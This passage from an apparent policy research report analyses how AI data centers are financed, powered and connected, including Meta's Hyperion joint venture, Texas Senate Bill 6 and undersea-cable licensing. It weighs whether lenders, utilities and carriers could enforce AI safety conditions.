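In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl formed a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. According to Meta (2025), the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

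Lenders supplied most of the money for Blue Owl's side. An SPV called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion from PIMCO, BlackRock, Apollo and others. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Blue Owl's own equity at about $2.5 billion and Quinn Emanuel at $3 billion, so around 90 percent of the funding was debt. This total is more than Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the construction cost, which would be $21.6 billion. Interest probably explains much of the difference, since it comes to about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until the campus opens, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects in 2029.

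Accounts differ on which entity the bondholders lent to. Van Nieuwerburgh and Quinn Emanuel treat Beignet as the joint venture. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes it as a company that borrowed to finance its partnership with Meta. If S&P is right, the borrower is Blue Owl's side of the venture, and there is one more entity between the bondholders and the campus.

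Meta's leases last four years. Meta can renew them until 2049, when the bonds mature, or leave at any renewal date. Four years of rent would not repay a bond that lasts more than 20, so Meta also gave the venture a *residual value guarantee*. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it must pay the difference between a guaranteed value and what the campus is then worth, up to a cap that Quinn Emanuel puts at $28 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) attributes a bidding war among lenders to this guarantee.

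For example, suppose the guaranteed value were $24 billion when Meta left and buyers would pay only $15 billion for the campus (both figures are invented). Meta would owe the $9 billion difference, so the venture could still raise the full $24 billion. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which include the first four leases. If Meta signs the fifth lease, it will pay rent until the bonds mature.

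Meta therefore bears most of the loss if demand for AI drops and the campus loses value. If a loss falls outside the guarantee's conditions or exceeds its cap, the owners' equity absorbs it first and the bondholders bear the rest. Bondholders also depend on Meta's ability to pay. If Meta failed, they would lose both the rent and the guarantee when the campus would be hardest to lease.

Meta pays for this flexibility through higher rent, which covers the extra interest on Beignet's debt. The debt carries 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, Meta keeps the borrowing off its balance sheet, which protects its credit rating and, he argues, its high share price.

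Under US accounting rules, a company must put such a venture on its own books if it both directs the decisions that most affect the venture's finances and has a large stake in the results. Meta concluded that it does not meet this test. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, singled out that judgment in Meta's annual report, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026).

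Blue Owl's funds own most of the building, but Meta manages the construction, will manage the property and will be the only tenant. An owner in that position has a majority vote but perhaps no staff on site, so it would learn about the tenant's work mainly from the tenant.

Five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, according to Moody's, and more than two-thirds were not yet on their balance sheets. IFR, a finance magazine, reports that Moody's criticized the companies' disclosures and disagrees with S&P over this kind of leasing. Meta's quarterly filing, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun as of March 2026.

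Meta repeated the Hyperion structure in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds owning 80 percent. Meta (2026) puts the development cost at about $14 billion and the debt at $12.5 billion. The leases again run for four years, with four options to extend. The guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time.

### Loans against chips, guaranteed rent and sale-leasebacks

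Neoclouds have weaker credit than hyperscalers and need to buy chips before their customers pay. Many therefore borrow against the chips. In May 2024 CoreWeave announced a $7.5 billion loan facility led by Blackstone and secured by CoreWeave's chips and customer contracts. The interest rate averaged about 11 percent. Repayments began in January 2026, when the chips' market value was falling sharply, according to Quinn Emanuel.

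Because chips lose value so fast, lenders rely more on the customer contracts. They set the size of the loan by how much customers have committed to pay, not by the chips' resale value, according to Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026). Many of these contracts require the customer to pay for a minimum amount of computing, even if it uses less.

A lender that relies on such contracts has reason to read them and check who the customers are, so it may know more about who uses the chips than the landlord or the bank that financed the building does. But the chips that secure its loan are often in someone else's data center, so it would need the landlord's cooperation to repossess them after a default.

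A financially stronger company can also back a weaker tenant's lease. TeraWulf, a former Bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025 to build a data center in Barker, New York. The tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud with ten-year leases. If Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent, Google must either pay a termination fee or take over the leases. In exchange, Google received rights to buy up to 14 percent of TeraWulf. The bonds were still rated below investment grade and paid 7.75 percent interest, but investors placed about $10 billion of orders for them.

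Google has promised more than $5 billion in such guarantees to former Bitcoin miners through Fluidstack. Like a lender, a guarantor can demand terms before it signs, and Google understands AI far better than most lenders do. But Google also competes with the AI developers that might use these buildings, so any condition it imposed on them would raise the same suspicion as a refusal by a landlord partly owned by a rival.

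In a sale-leaseback, the hyperscaler builds first and brings in outside money afterward, as in Amazon's deal with Blackstone's data center trust. Amazon's cloud business guarantees the rent. Lenders have committed to provide half of the purchase price to the joint venture that will own the buildings, Rojas reports, which is much less debt than at Hyperion.

*BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the price implies first-year income of 7 percent, or about $350 million on $5 billion. The rent rises 2.75 percent a year, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, and would total about $4.9 billion over the first 12 years, almost the whole price. The trust takes little construction risk because the buildings already exist, but it bought in too late to influence how Amazon designed or equipped them.

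### What a lender can do, and when

A lender's rights come from the loan agreement and related contracts, so they vary from deal to deal. The table lists the usual rights for a construction loan to an SPV.

| Right | When the lender can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before closing | Before the loan takes effect | Refuse to lend, or demand changes to the lease, guarantees or permits |
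| Conditions before each payout | During construction | Hold back an installment if, for example, work is late or a required certificate is missing |
| Covenants | Until the borrower repays | Hold the borrower to promises, such as obeying the law or seeking consent before changing the main lease |
| Information rights | Until the borrower repays | Receive accounts and progress reports, and often inspect the site |
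| Default | After a serious breach that the borrower fails to fix in time | Demand full repayment, collect the rent directly, or take and sell the property |
| Step-in | When the borrower is failing, if the contracts provide for it | Take the borrower's place, or appoint a new operator, so that the lease continues |
| Refinancing | When the loan falls due | Decline to lend again, or set new terms |

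*Covenants* are promises in a loan agreement that give the lender stated remedies if the borrower breaks them. They bind the SPV, which is the landlord. An AI developer that rents computing from the landlord's tenant has made no promises to the lender, so its conduct would breach the loan only if the landlord had made a promise about that conduct. But if a new statute required landlords to check their customers, a landlord that ignored it might also default on its debt by breaching the covenant to obey the law.

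Step-in rights exist to keep the tenant in place. A lender that takes over a failing landlord wants the rent to continue, so it normally promises not to disturb a tenant that pays.

Information rights may become more useful. Clifford Chance expects contracts for AI computing to include detailed rights to audit measured output and security, partly so lenders can confirm they will get paid. The same measurements could help establish how much computing a customer uses, but they would reveal much less about whether the customer uses it safely.

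Bondholders typically have less control than construction lenders. They often pay in full at the start, so they can't withhold later installments, and a trustee acts for them under fixed terms. When a hyperscaler sells bonds in its own name, investors usually have no claim on any particular building. According to Quinn Emanuel, hyperscalers sold about $121 billion of such bonds in 2025, more than four times their five-year average.

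### Why timing matters

Lenders have the most bargaining power before closing, when they have not yet committed to lend. They can turn a project down for almost any lawful reason, including discomfort with the tenant. After closing, a lender that withheld an installment of the loan would breach the contract unless the contract allowed it.

The lender's exposure also grows with each payment it makes to the borrower. When it has paid out half of a $1.95 billion loan, it has security over an unfinished hall that earns no rent, and stopping the work would reduce the value of that collateral. Once the building opens, the borrower has all the money, and the lender can do little beyond monitoring unless the borrower defaults.

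Lenders regain bargaining power when the loan falls due, because an SPV rarely has the cash to repay in full and needs a new loan. Moody's warned in October 2026 about the volume of private loans across all industries that mature from 2027 to 2029. Many of these loans date from 2020 to 2022, when interest rates were much lower, according to Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet. Moody's added that late construction, a missing power connection or an unready tenant can delay a data center's income and make refinancing harder.

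Many of those loans therefore predate the AI boom and have nothing to do with data centers. But construction loans commonly last three to five years, so those from 2024 and 2025 will start to fall due in the same period. Data center owners will then compete for credit with many other borrowers. S&P Global Ratings expects the riskiest US corporate debt falling due each year to rise from $56.6 billion in 2026 to a peak of $215 billion in 2028.

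Refinancing gives lenders no such opening at Hyperion, because its bonds run until 2049. Refinancing matters more for construction loans and for neoclouds, which must borrow again within a few years to replace chips that wear out or become outdated. These borrowers also have the fewest alternatives. S&P expects credit to remain available in 2027, but weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

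Coen (2026) reports in *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* that lenders have already become choosier about data centers. Their concerns are commercial, such as doubts about data centers as an investment and local opposition to building them. A strong tenant still attracts plenty of lenders. Even with a neocloud as the tenant, investors ordered about three times as many TeraWulf bonds as were on offer, so one investor's refusal would not have stopped the sale.

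### How concentrated the lending is

Nobody publishes lenders' market shares, so the concentration index used earlier for owners can't be calculated for lenders. The evidence suggests a small number of firms arrange the financing and many more end up holding it.

Private credit funds originate most data center debt, and Quinn Emanuel names Blackstone, Blue Owl, Apollo, PIMCO and BlackRock as the main ones. Several are also landlords. Blackstone owns QTS, led CoreWeave's chip-backed loan and is a sponsor of the Michigan campus leased to Oracle. BlackRock lent to Hyperion, and its funds are the majority owner at El Paso. Blue Owl had more than 130 data centers open or under construction in October 2026, with nearly 14 gigawatts of leased and owned capacity.

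The advisers overlap as well. Morgan Stanley alone ran the sale of Hyperion's bonds, and it advised Meta on El Paso with J.P. Morgan. Both deals used the same three main law firms: Latham & Watkins for Meta, Kirkland & Ellis for the investors and Milbank for the banks. Lawyers reuse documents from one deal to the next, so a new standard term could spread quickly if these firms adopted it. Their clients would have to accept it first, and a borrower with several competing offers could ask to have it removed.

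Banks and funds often don't keep the loans they arrange. In a *syndicated* loan, the arranger divides the debt among a group of lenders, who may sell their shares later. Bonds and securitizations spread debt further, to insurers, pension funds and other investors. This limits how much each of them can lose, but it also gives them less reason to watch the borrower closely. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that lenders who plan to sell a loan may check it less carefully, and he cites early evidence of this in data center mortgages.

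Resale also spreads decision-making power among many investors. In a syndicated loan, lenders holding a majority of the debt usually have to agree before the group can waive a covenant or demand early repayment. Holders of a stated share of a bond issue generally have to act together to instruct the trustee. An investor with $100 million of Hyperion's bonds holds less than 0.4 percent of them. If it disliked how Meta used the campus, it could sell its bonds, but the buyer would take over the same claim and the campus would run as before.

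## Who controls the electricity and the fiber?

A utility can disconnect a data center from the grid, which gives it more direct physical control over the computers than any lender has. But the law generally requires a utility to serve every customer that meets its published terms, and the orders that can force a data center to use less power exist to protect the grid. Fiber carriers have less control, because most large sites buy from several of them.

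### How a large site gets power

A company that wants to build a data center first asks the local utility for an *interconnection*, a physical link to the grid with the right to draw a stated amount of power. The utility, often with the regional grid operator, studies whether the existing lines can carry the new *load* (anything that draws power) and what upgrades would be needed. The applicant pays for the studies, and usually also has to post money as security and show that it controls the land.

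The utility and the customer then sign a service agreement, which sets the maximum demand, a schedule for reaching it and often a minimum payment. AEP Ohio, for example, makes new data centers above 25 megawatts pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Such terms protect other customers from paying for lines to a campus that never opens.

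Power reaches a data center at high voltage, and a substation at or near the site lowers the voltage. The company that delivers the power may not be the one that sells it. In much of the South and West, a single utility generates, delivers and sells electricity, while in Texas and much of the Northeast, customers can choose among competing sellers. A large user can also put a power plant on its own site or sign a long-term contract with a power producer, as Amazon did in 2025 for up to 1,920 megawatts from Talen Energy's nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

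| Part of the supply | Usual owner | Control over the data center |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | A utility, an independent producer or an infrastructure fund | Can stop selling, but the customer can usually buy other power over the same wires |
| Transmission and local lines | An investor-owned, public or cooperative utility | Can disconnect the site on grounds the law allows |
| Regional grid operations | A grid operator, which usually owns no lines | Can order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency |
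| Substation | The utility or the customer | Little by itself, because the utility can still open the breakers on its own lines |
| On-site plant and backup generators | The landlord, the tenant or a specialist power company | Can keep the site running without the grid |

### Who owns the utilities and power plants

Investor-owned companies serve most US electricity customers, and cities, cooperatives and public agencies serve the rest. Infrastructure funds have begun to buy some of these companies outright. In December 2025, GIP and Canada's national pension investor completed their purchase of ALLETE, the parent of Minnesota Power, for $6.2 billion including debt. Blackstone agreed in May 2025 to buy TXNM Energy, which owns utilities in New Mexico and Texas, for $11.5 billion including debt, subject to regulators' approval. In March 2026, a group led by GIP and the Swedish investment firm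 EQT agreed to buy AES, which owns utilities in Indiana and Ohio and sells power to technology companies.

GIP also part-owns the landlords CyrusOne and Aligned, and Blackstone owns QTS. A single investment firm can therefore own both a company that needs power and a company that supplies it. Competing landlords could reasonably worry that the supplier would connect its owner's data centers first. State regulators try to prevent such favoritism with rules on dealings between affiliated companies.

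State regulators usually also have to approve the sale of a utility. Minnesota's utility commission approved the ALLETE purchase only with conditions meant to protect customers, after an administrative law judge recommended rejecting it. The sale of an ordinary data center landlord, such as Aligned, needs no such approval, so the state doesn't get the same opportunity to set terms for the new owners.

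Landlords and power companies can also work together without common ownership. KKR, which co-owns CyrusOne, launched a data center company called Helix Digital Infrastructure in June 2026 with more than $10 billion of commitments. According to The Real Deal's *Billions flow across data center deals despite headwinds* (2026), Nvidia and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund are partners, and the Texas generator Vistra is the "preferred power provider", which makes Vistra a supplier but not necessarily an owner.

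Helix aims to sell hyperscalers buildings, power and connectivity together. A landlord that also arranged the power and fiber would know more about a site than one that only rented out the building, and would be harder for a tenant to replace.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, or Senate Bill 6, is the clearest example of a law written for very large power users. It took effect in June 2025 and applies mainly to the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs for most of the state. Its connection standards cover any customer whose new or expanded connection would bring a single site's load above 75 megawatts, though the state's Public Utility Commission may set a lower threshold.

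The 60,000-chip cluster described in the 2024 proposals would draw slightly more than 75 megawatts, so a site built for frontier training would normally be covered, although newer chips do more computing per watt.

The customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. It must also describe any backup generators that could supply at least half of the site's demand, and prove that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. ERCOT can see this information, but the law keeps customers' details from the public. The disclosures help planners remove duplicate requests from their forecasts and find spare generation in an emergency. They don't cover who will use the computers or for what, so if a landlord applies for the connection, the utility may never learn which AI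 developer will rent computing there.

Senate Bill 6 also provides for four kinds of *curtailment*, a temporary cut in the power a customer takes from the grid.

| Kind of curtailment | Loads covered | When it applies | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generation | Sites over the 75-megawatt threshold with enough backup for half their demand | In or near an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Runs its generators or cuts its load |
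| *Firm load shed*, the last-resort blackouts that stop the whole grid from failing | Most customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025 | When ERCOT orders utilities to cut off customers | Accepts curtailment, using equipment installed before connection |
| Co-location | New large loads beside certain existing power plants | In events that the commission specifies | Cuts its load as the commission's order requires |
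| Paid reduction | Volunteers with at least 75 megawatts of demand | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Cuts its load until the emergency ends |

Co-location gives the state the most room to set individual terms. ERCOT first studies the effect of diverting an existing plant's output to a new customer beside it. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose reasonable conditions. If the commission does nothing, the arrangement counts as approved. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that the data center cut its load rapidly in grid emergencies. Wilden (2026) suggests in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the order could become a template.

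The local utility may object to such an arrangement for "reasonable cause including a violation of other law". If Texas later passed an AI safety statute, a utility could try to use this clause against a developer that violated the statute. But the commission's conditions must serve grid reliability, so the clause would be a weak basis for an AI safety condition.

### How strictly Texas has applied the law

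The commission softened its connection rule before adopting it in September 2026. It dropped a proposed nonrefundable fee and gave projects more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have been $50,000 a megawatt, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt campus. Applicants now pay a flat $100,000 for the first study (Novaknown, 2026, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*). A project can fall 24 months behind schedule, rather than the proposed six, before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

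Requests to connect to ERCOT's grid reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded. About 90 percent of that was for data centers. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests*, reports that Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and that ERCOT delayed its first group review. About 300 large data centers faced delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), though Abbott's directive left out many other projects. ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

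The pause shows that a state can use the grid to hold up hundreds of projects at once, including projects whose owners have land, money and tenants. It was meant to establish which requests were real and whether the grid could serve them. It affected only new connections, so existing data centers kept running.

Large power users have resisted even conditions that clearly concern the grid. ERCOT's new "ride-through" standards require large users to stay connected through brief disturbances, because a sudden loss of demand can destabilize the grid. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, a representative of large users estimates that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million a megawatt. Data centers and other industrial users have also argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers of any size. They would presumably make the same argument, more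 forcefully, against a condition about AI safety.

### The federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Most of Texas is outside federal electricity regulation because its grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's. States regulate sales to final customers and the siting of data centers.

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. FERC instead issued separate orders to six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026, requiring each to justify its existing terms for large loads or propose new ones. Those operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's load (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

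The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected above 69 kilovolts and not co-located with a power plant. They encourage larger financial commitments from applicants and faster studies. They also call for operating requirements. Wilson and Li list these as live measurement, limits on how quickly consumption may rise or fall, and the ability to disconnect a site remotely.

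These rules are not yet final. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five operators had submitted proposals by November 19. PJM, whose territory includes northern Virginia's data centers, proposed to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators concentrated on flexible consumption, on rules for customers that bring their own power supply, or on making costs clearer. FERC has kept its national docket open, so a general rule could still follow.

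FERC had already rejected most of an earlier PJM plan on October 9. The plan would have curtailed large loads that did not bring matching new generation, which FERC found intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had a strong grid-related reason for treating those customers differently, and a grid operator that sorted customers by the safety of their AI models would have a much weaker reason under the same law.

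### What an order to power down can achieve

Texas and FERC have answered one practical question about controlling AI through electricity by showing that a government can refuse to connect a large data center unless it installs equipment that lets someone else cut its grid supply. Data center companies still apply to connect, and some accept more control in exchange for earlier service. Texas lets large customers connect sooner if they agree to have their power reduced when local lines are full, according to the American Public Power Association.

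But a data center ordered to stop drawing power from the grid can keep computing, because the backup provision of Senate Bill 6 allows it to switch to its own generators. Even if it did shut down for a few hours in a heat wave, a training run would be delayed by only about that long, because developers regularly save the partly trained model and can restart from the last saved copy. An order meant to stop dangerous development would have to last much longer and cover on-site power too.

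The triggers are the larger obstacle. ERCOT can measure a shortage of generation and act on it within minutes, using staff and instruments it already has, but no equivalent instrument measures whether a model is dangerous. A law that added AI safety to the triggers would need some other body to determine that a model is dangerous, and would have to specify exactly what the utility must do after that determination.

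### Why a utility can't choose its customers

A regulated utility usually has a local monopoly over the wires. In return it has a *duty to serve*, which means it must supply anyone in its territory who meets its published terms and treat similar customers alike. It may refuse or disconnect a customer for unpaid bills, dangerous equipment, tampering or a shortage of capacity, but not because it disapproves of a lawful product. Without this duty, a private monopoly could decide which lawful businesses operate in its territory.

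Telephone companies once faced a similar question over illegal betting. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a California appeals court held that a telephone company could not refuse service because it believed people would use information sent over its lines to break gambling laws. Congress later passed the Wire Act of 1961, which requires a carrier to cut off a line after a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that a customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The agency decides whether the customer has broken the law, and the act protects the carrier from liability for complying.

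A similar statute could let a utility help oversee AI without requiring it to understand AI. The statute would name the official who decides, let the customer appeal, and protect the utility from lawsuits.

Utilities have some room to treat an industry differently when serving it brings extra cost or risk. A public utility in Grant County, Washington, put cryptocurrency miners in a separate and more expensive rate class, and federal courts upheld it. Governments can go further and lift the duty to serve. British Columbia suspended new connections for cryptocurrency mining in December 2022 to save power for other users, and a court there upheld the suspension in 2024. In both places the decision rested on the industry's demand for electricity, so officials did not need to judge how any particular company behaved.

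### On-site power

A data center with its own power plant can avoid much of this control, because grid operators and utilities can't reduce or cut off power they don't supply. The American Public Power Association notes that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the state.

A data center owner that builds its own power plant depends on other suppliers instead of the utility. Most large on-site plants burn gas, so the owner needs an air permit, usually a pipeline, and turbines, which can take years to arrive. A gas supplier could in principle cut off the site, but interstate pipelines must offer service without undue discrimination. Many owners also want a grid connection for backup or to sell spare power, which makes them subject to the grid's rules again.

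A data center that buys the output of an existing plant next door avoids less regulation. Under FERC's December 2025 order to PJM, the plant owner must wait until any transmission upgrades needed for reliability are in service before diverting capacity that the grid relies on. The owner also has to pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

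### Utilities as gatekeepers

A utility does well on the test of knowledge only for physical facts. It knows where a large site is, who applied for the connection and how much power the site draws, and its meter may help distinguish training from inference. It doesn't know who a cloud company's customers are or what their models can do. Utilities are therefore useful for checking whether any large site has gone unreported, which is a whistleblower's role in Kraakman's terms.

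Utilities have more physical power over a site without its own plant than any other company in the chain, but their legal power to use it is narrow. They normally want to connect more data centers, because regulators let investor-owned utilities earn a return on the lines and substations they build. Politics can change this, because a company that depends on state officials for its prices has good reason to follow their lead. The Texas utility Oncor had nearly 300 gigawatts of potential new load when the governor announced his pause. Executives at its parent company, Sempra, nonetheless supported the pause, citing growing public opposition and the need for lasting solutions, according to Penrod (2026), in *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*.

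A developer also has difficulty getting around a utility's refusal in the short run, because no competitor can run a second set of wires to the same campus. With enough money and time, a developer can move to another utility's territory or build its own power plant. A rule covering every utility and large private plants would leave developers far fewer ways to avoid it than one covering only the grid.

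### Who owns the fiber

Data centers use three kinds of fiber network. *Metro* networks link buildings within a city, *long-haul* networks link cities, and *undersea* cables link continents. In the United States, Lumen, Zayo, AT&T and Verizon own large metro and long-haul networks, alongside many regional companies. Funds run by EQT and by SoftBank's DigitalBridge own Zayo.

Hyperscalers often lease *dark fiber*, strands that the owner leaves unlit so the customer can attach its own equipment. They may also buy an *indefeasible right of use*, a right to particular strands or capacity that commonly lasts about 20 years and resembles ownership. Under either arrangement, the fiber's owner knows little about the traffic and has little freedom to withdraw.

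Telephone companies once built most undersea cables through consortiums, but hyperscalers now own some themselves. Google owns several outright, Microsoft and Meta built one across the Atlantic with the Spanish company Telxius, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would build its own 50,000-kilometer system. On many routes, the AI developer or its cloud provider therefore owns part of the network that a carrier would have to withhold from the developer.

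Most large data centers buy service from at least two carriers and bring the fiber in by separate routes, because construction crews regularly cut cables by accident. Many landlords also invite several carriers into the building so that tenants can compare prices. Having more than one carrier protects a data center as well against a carrier that deliberately refuses service as it does against an accidental cut.

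### Undersea-cable licenses and Team Telecom

US law places more demanding duties on owners of undersea cables than on owners of any other part of the network. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a license to land or operate a cable between the United States and another country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues these licenses for 25 years. The license holders include the owner of the US landing station and companies that hold at least 5 percent of the cable and use its US end.

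When an applicant has significant foreign ownership, the FCC generally refers the application to an interagency group called Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. The group can recommend approval, denial, or approval on condition that the owner signs a security agreement. These agreements typically control who may enter landing stations, which equipment suppliers the owner may use, and how quickly it must report a breach. The government can inspect sites and demand records for as long as the agreement lasts.

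Google and Meta accepted terms like these for the Pacific Light cable. They had planned to connect it to Hong Kong, but Team Telecom recommended against that link in 2020 because China's government might obtain Americans' data. The companies signed agreements in 2021 covering only the links to Taiwan and the Philippines. The agreements require them to assess the risks to sensitive data every year and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours.

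The government can enforce continuing duties like these. In 2021 the FCC revoked China Telecom's authority to provide telephone and data service in the United States, partly because federal agencies had concluded that the company broke earlier security commitments. That authority came from a different kind of license, but Team Telecom's reviews and agreements cover both kinds.

Team Telecom's agreements resemble a safety condition more closely than anything in electricity law does. They last for years, allow outside inspection and require the owner to be able to shut down the service. They work because a statute forbids operation without a license and because officials with security expertise write the terms and monitor compliance. An ordinary data center needs no comparable federal license. The agreements concern spying, sabotage and access to data, so a cable owner could comply fully while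 its customers trained any model they liked.

### Carriers as gatekeepers

A carrier can measure how much data moves between two points, but encryption hides the content, and with dark fiber the carrier may not even see the volume. Cutting every outside connection would quickly stop a model from serving the public, but a training run inside one campus could continue on the local network if the data were already there. Carriers earn money from traffic, so they have no financial reason to refuse it. Those that offer service to the general public also have a duty, like a utility's, to serve customers without unreasonable discrimination, although this duty often doesn't cover privately negotiated fiber contracts.

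Carriers most clearly fail the substitution test, because a data center with three of them is barely affected by losing one. The exception is a training run spread over distant campuses, which may need far more capacity between them than ordinary business traffic does. Few companies can provide such links, and an order for one would give the carrier early notice of the project. A hyperscaler that already owns the fiber between its campuses would not have to place that order.

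## Whose buildings and money do the leading AI developers depend on?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest frontier developers, own very little of the computing hardware they use and none of the largest buildings that house it. Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly own both. Independent landlords, who neither use the chips in their buildings nor rent them out, hold a little over a quarter of the capacity in the table below, and two of them hold most of that.

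Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of 99 AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts of *IT power*, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site listed at 824 megawatts probably has between 590 and 1,150.

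The table covers the largest sites whose owners and users are at least partly known. An asterisk marks an owner or operator inferred from other facts, usually because the chip owner appears to have no landlord.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Building owner | Operator | Chip owner | Main outside financier | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | SpaceX* | SpaceX* | SpaceX | Unknown | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor |
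| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary | Crusoe* | Oracle | Lenders led by JPMorgan | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Meta, with one building owned by QTS | Meta* | Meta | Unknown | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | QTS* | Unknown | Microsoft | Unknown | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | Microsoft* | Microsoft* | Microsoft | Unknown | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
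| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 | SpaceX* | SpaceX* | SpaceX | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Madison Mega Site, Mississippi | 284 | Amazon* | Amazon* | Amazon | Unknown | Possibly Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner, New York | 210 | TeraWulf | Unknown | AI XPV Platform | Bondholders (building), Apollo-led lenders (chips) | Probably Anthropic |
| Four smaller Meta sites | 578 | Meta* | Meta* | Meta | Unknown | Meta |
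| Sixteen Google sites | Not available | Google*, except one unknown | Google* | Google | Unknown | Google |

Google's sites are hard to compare with the rest because Epoch AI lists them by computing power, measured in the equivalent number of H100 chips. Their expected total by early December 2026 is equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s. The site whose owner is unknown, at Goodnight, Texas, accounts for about a tenth of that.

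### OpenAI's campus in Abilene

The Abilene campus is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program. Its owner is a joint venture between Blue Owl's funds, the data center developer Crusoe, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment and advisory firm. The site stands on a larger campus belonging to Lancium, which Blackstone backs, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026).

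The money came in two rounds. The first was a $3.4 billion venture for 206 megawatts, with a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025). The second raised the budget to $15 billion for eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Lenders led by JPMorgan supplied another $7.1 billion, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. The two loans total $9.4 billion. Sacra, a research firm, reports a similar $9.6 billion of debt, along with $5 billion of equity and a 15-year lease. Debt therefore covers about two-thirds of the cost, a smaller share than at Meta's Hyperion.

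Oracle leases the buildings in Abilene, owns the chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the opening of the first building to September 2025 and estimates that all eight were running by November 2026. Oracle, rather than the landlord, reported on delivery, with an executive saying on September 10 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer".

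Suppose JPMorgan wanted OpenAI to meet a safety condition at Abilene. The loan agreement would have to oblige the joint venture to put the condition in its lease, the lease would have to oblige Oracle to put it in its cloud contract, and Oracle would have to enforce it against its own customer. That takes three contracts, and each company in the middle would be risking income on behalf of the one above it. The parties have already signed all of them. (PFI describes the site as leased to both OpenAI and Oracle, and if OpenAI is a party to the lease, the chain is one contract shorter.)

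### Amazon's campus in Indiana

At New Carlisle, Amazon fills nearly every role that five companies share at Abilene. It owns the campus, designs and owns the chips, and rents the computing to Anthropic. According to TelcoNews, Amazon plans 30 buildings on the 1,200-acre site, and they will draw 2.2 gigawatts. Amazon can pay for a campus like this from its own cash and corporate bonds, so no lender needs a claim on the property. The local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, is the only outside company with direct physical control.

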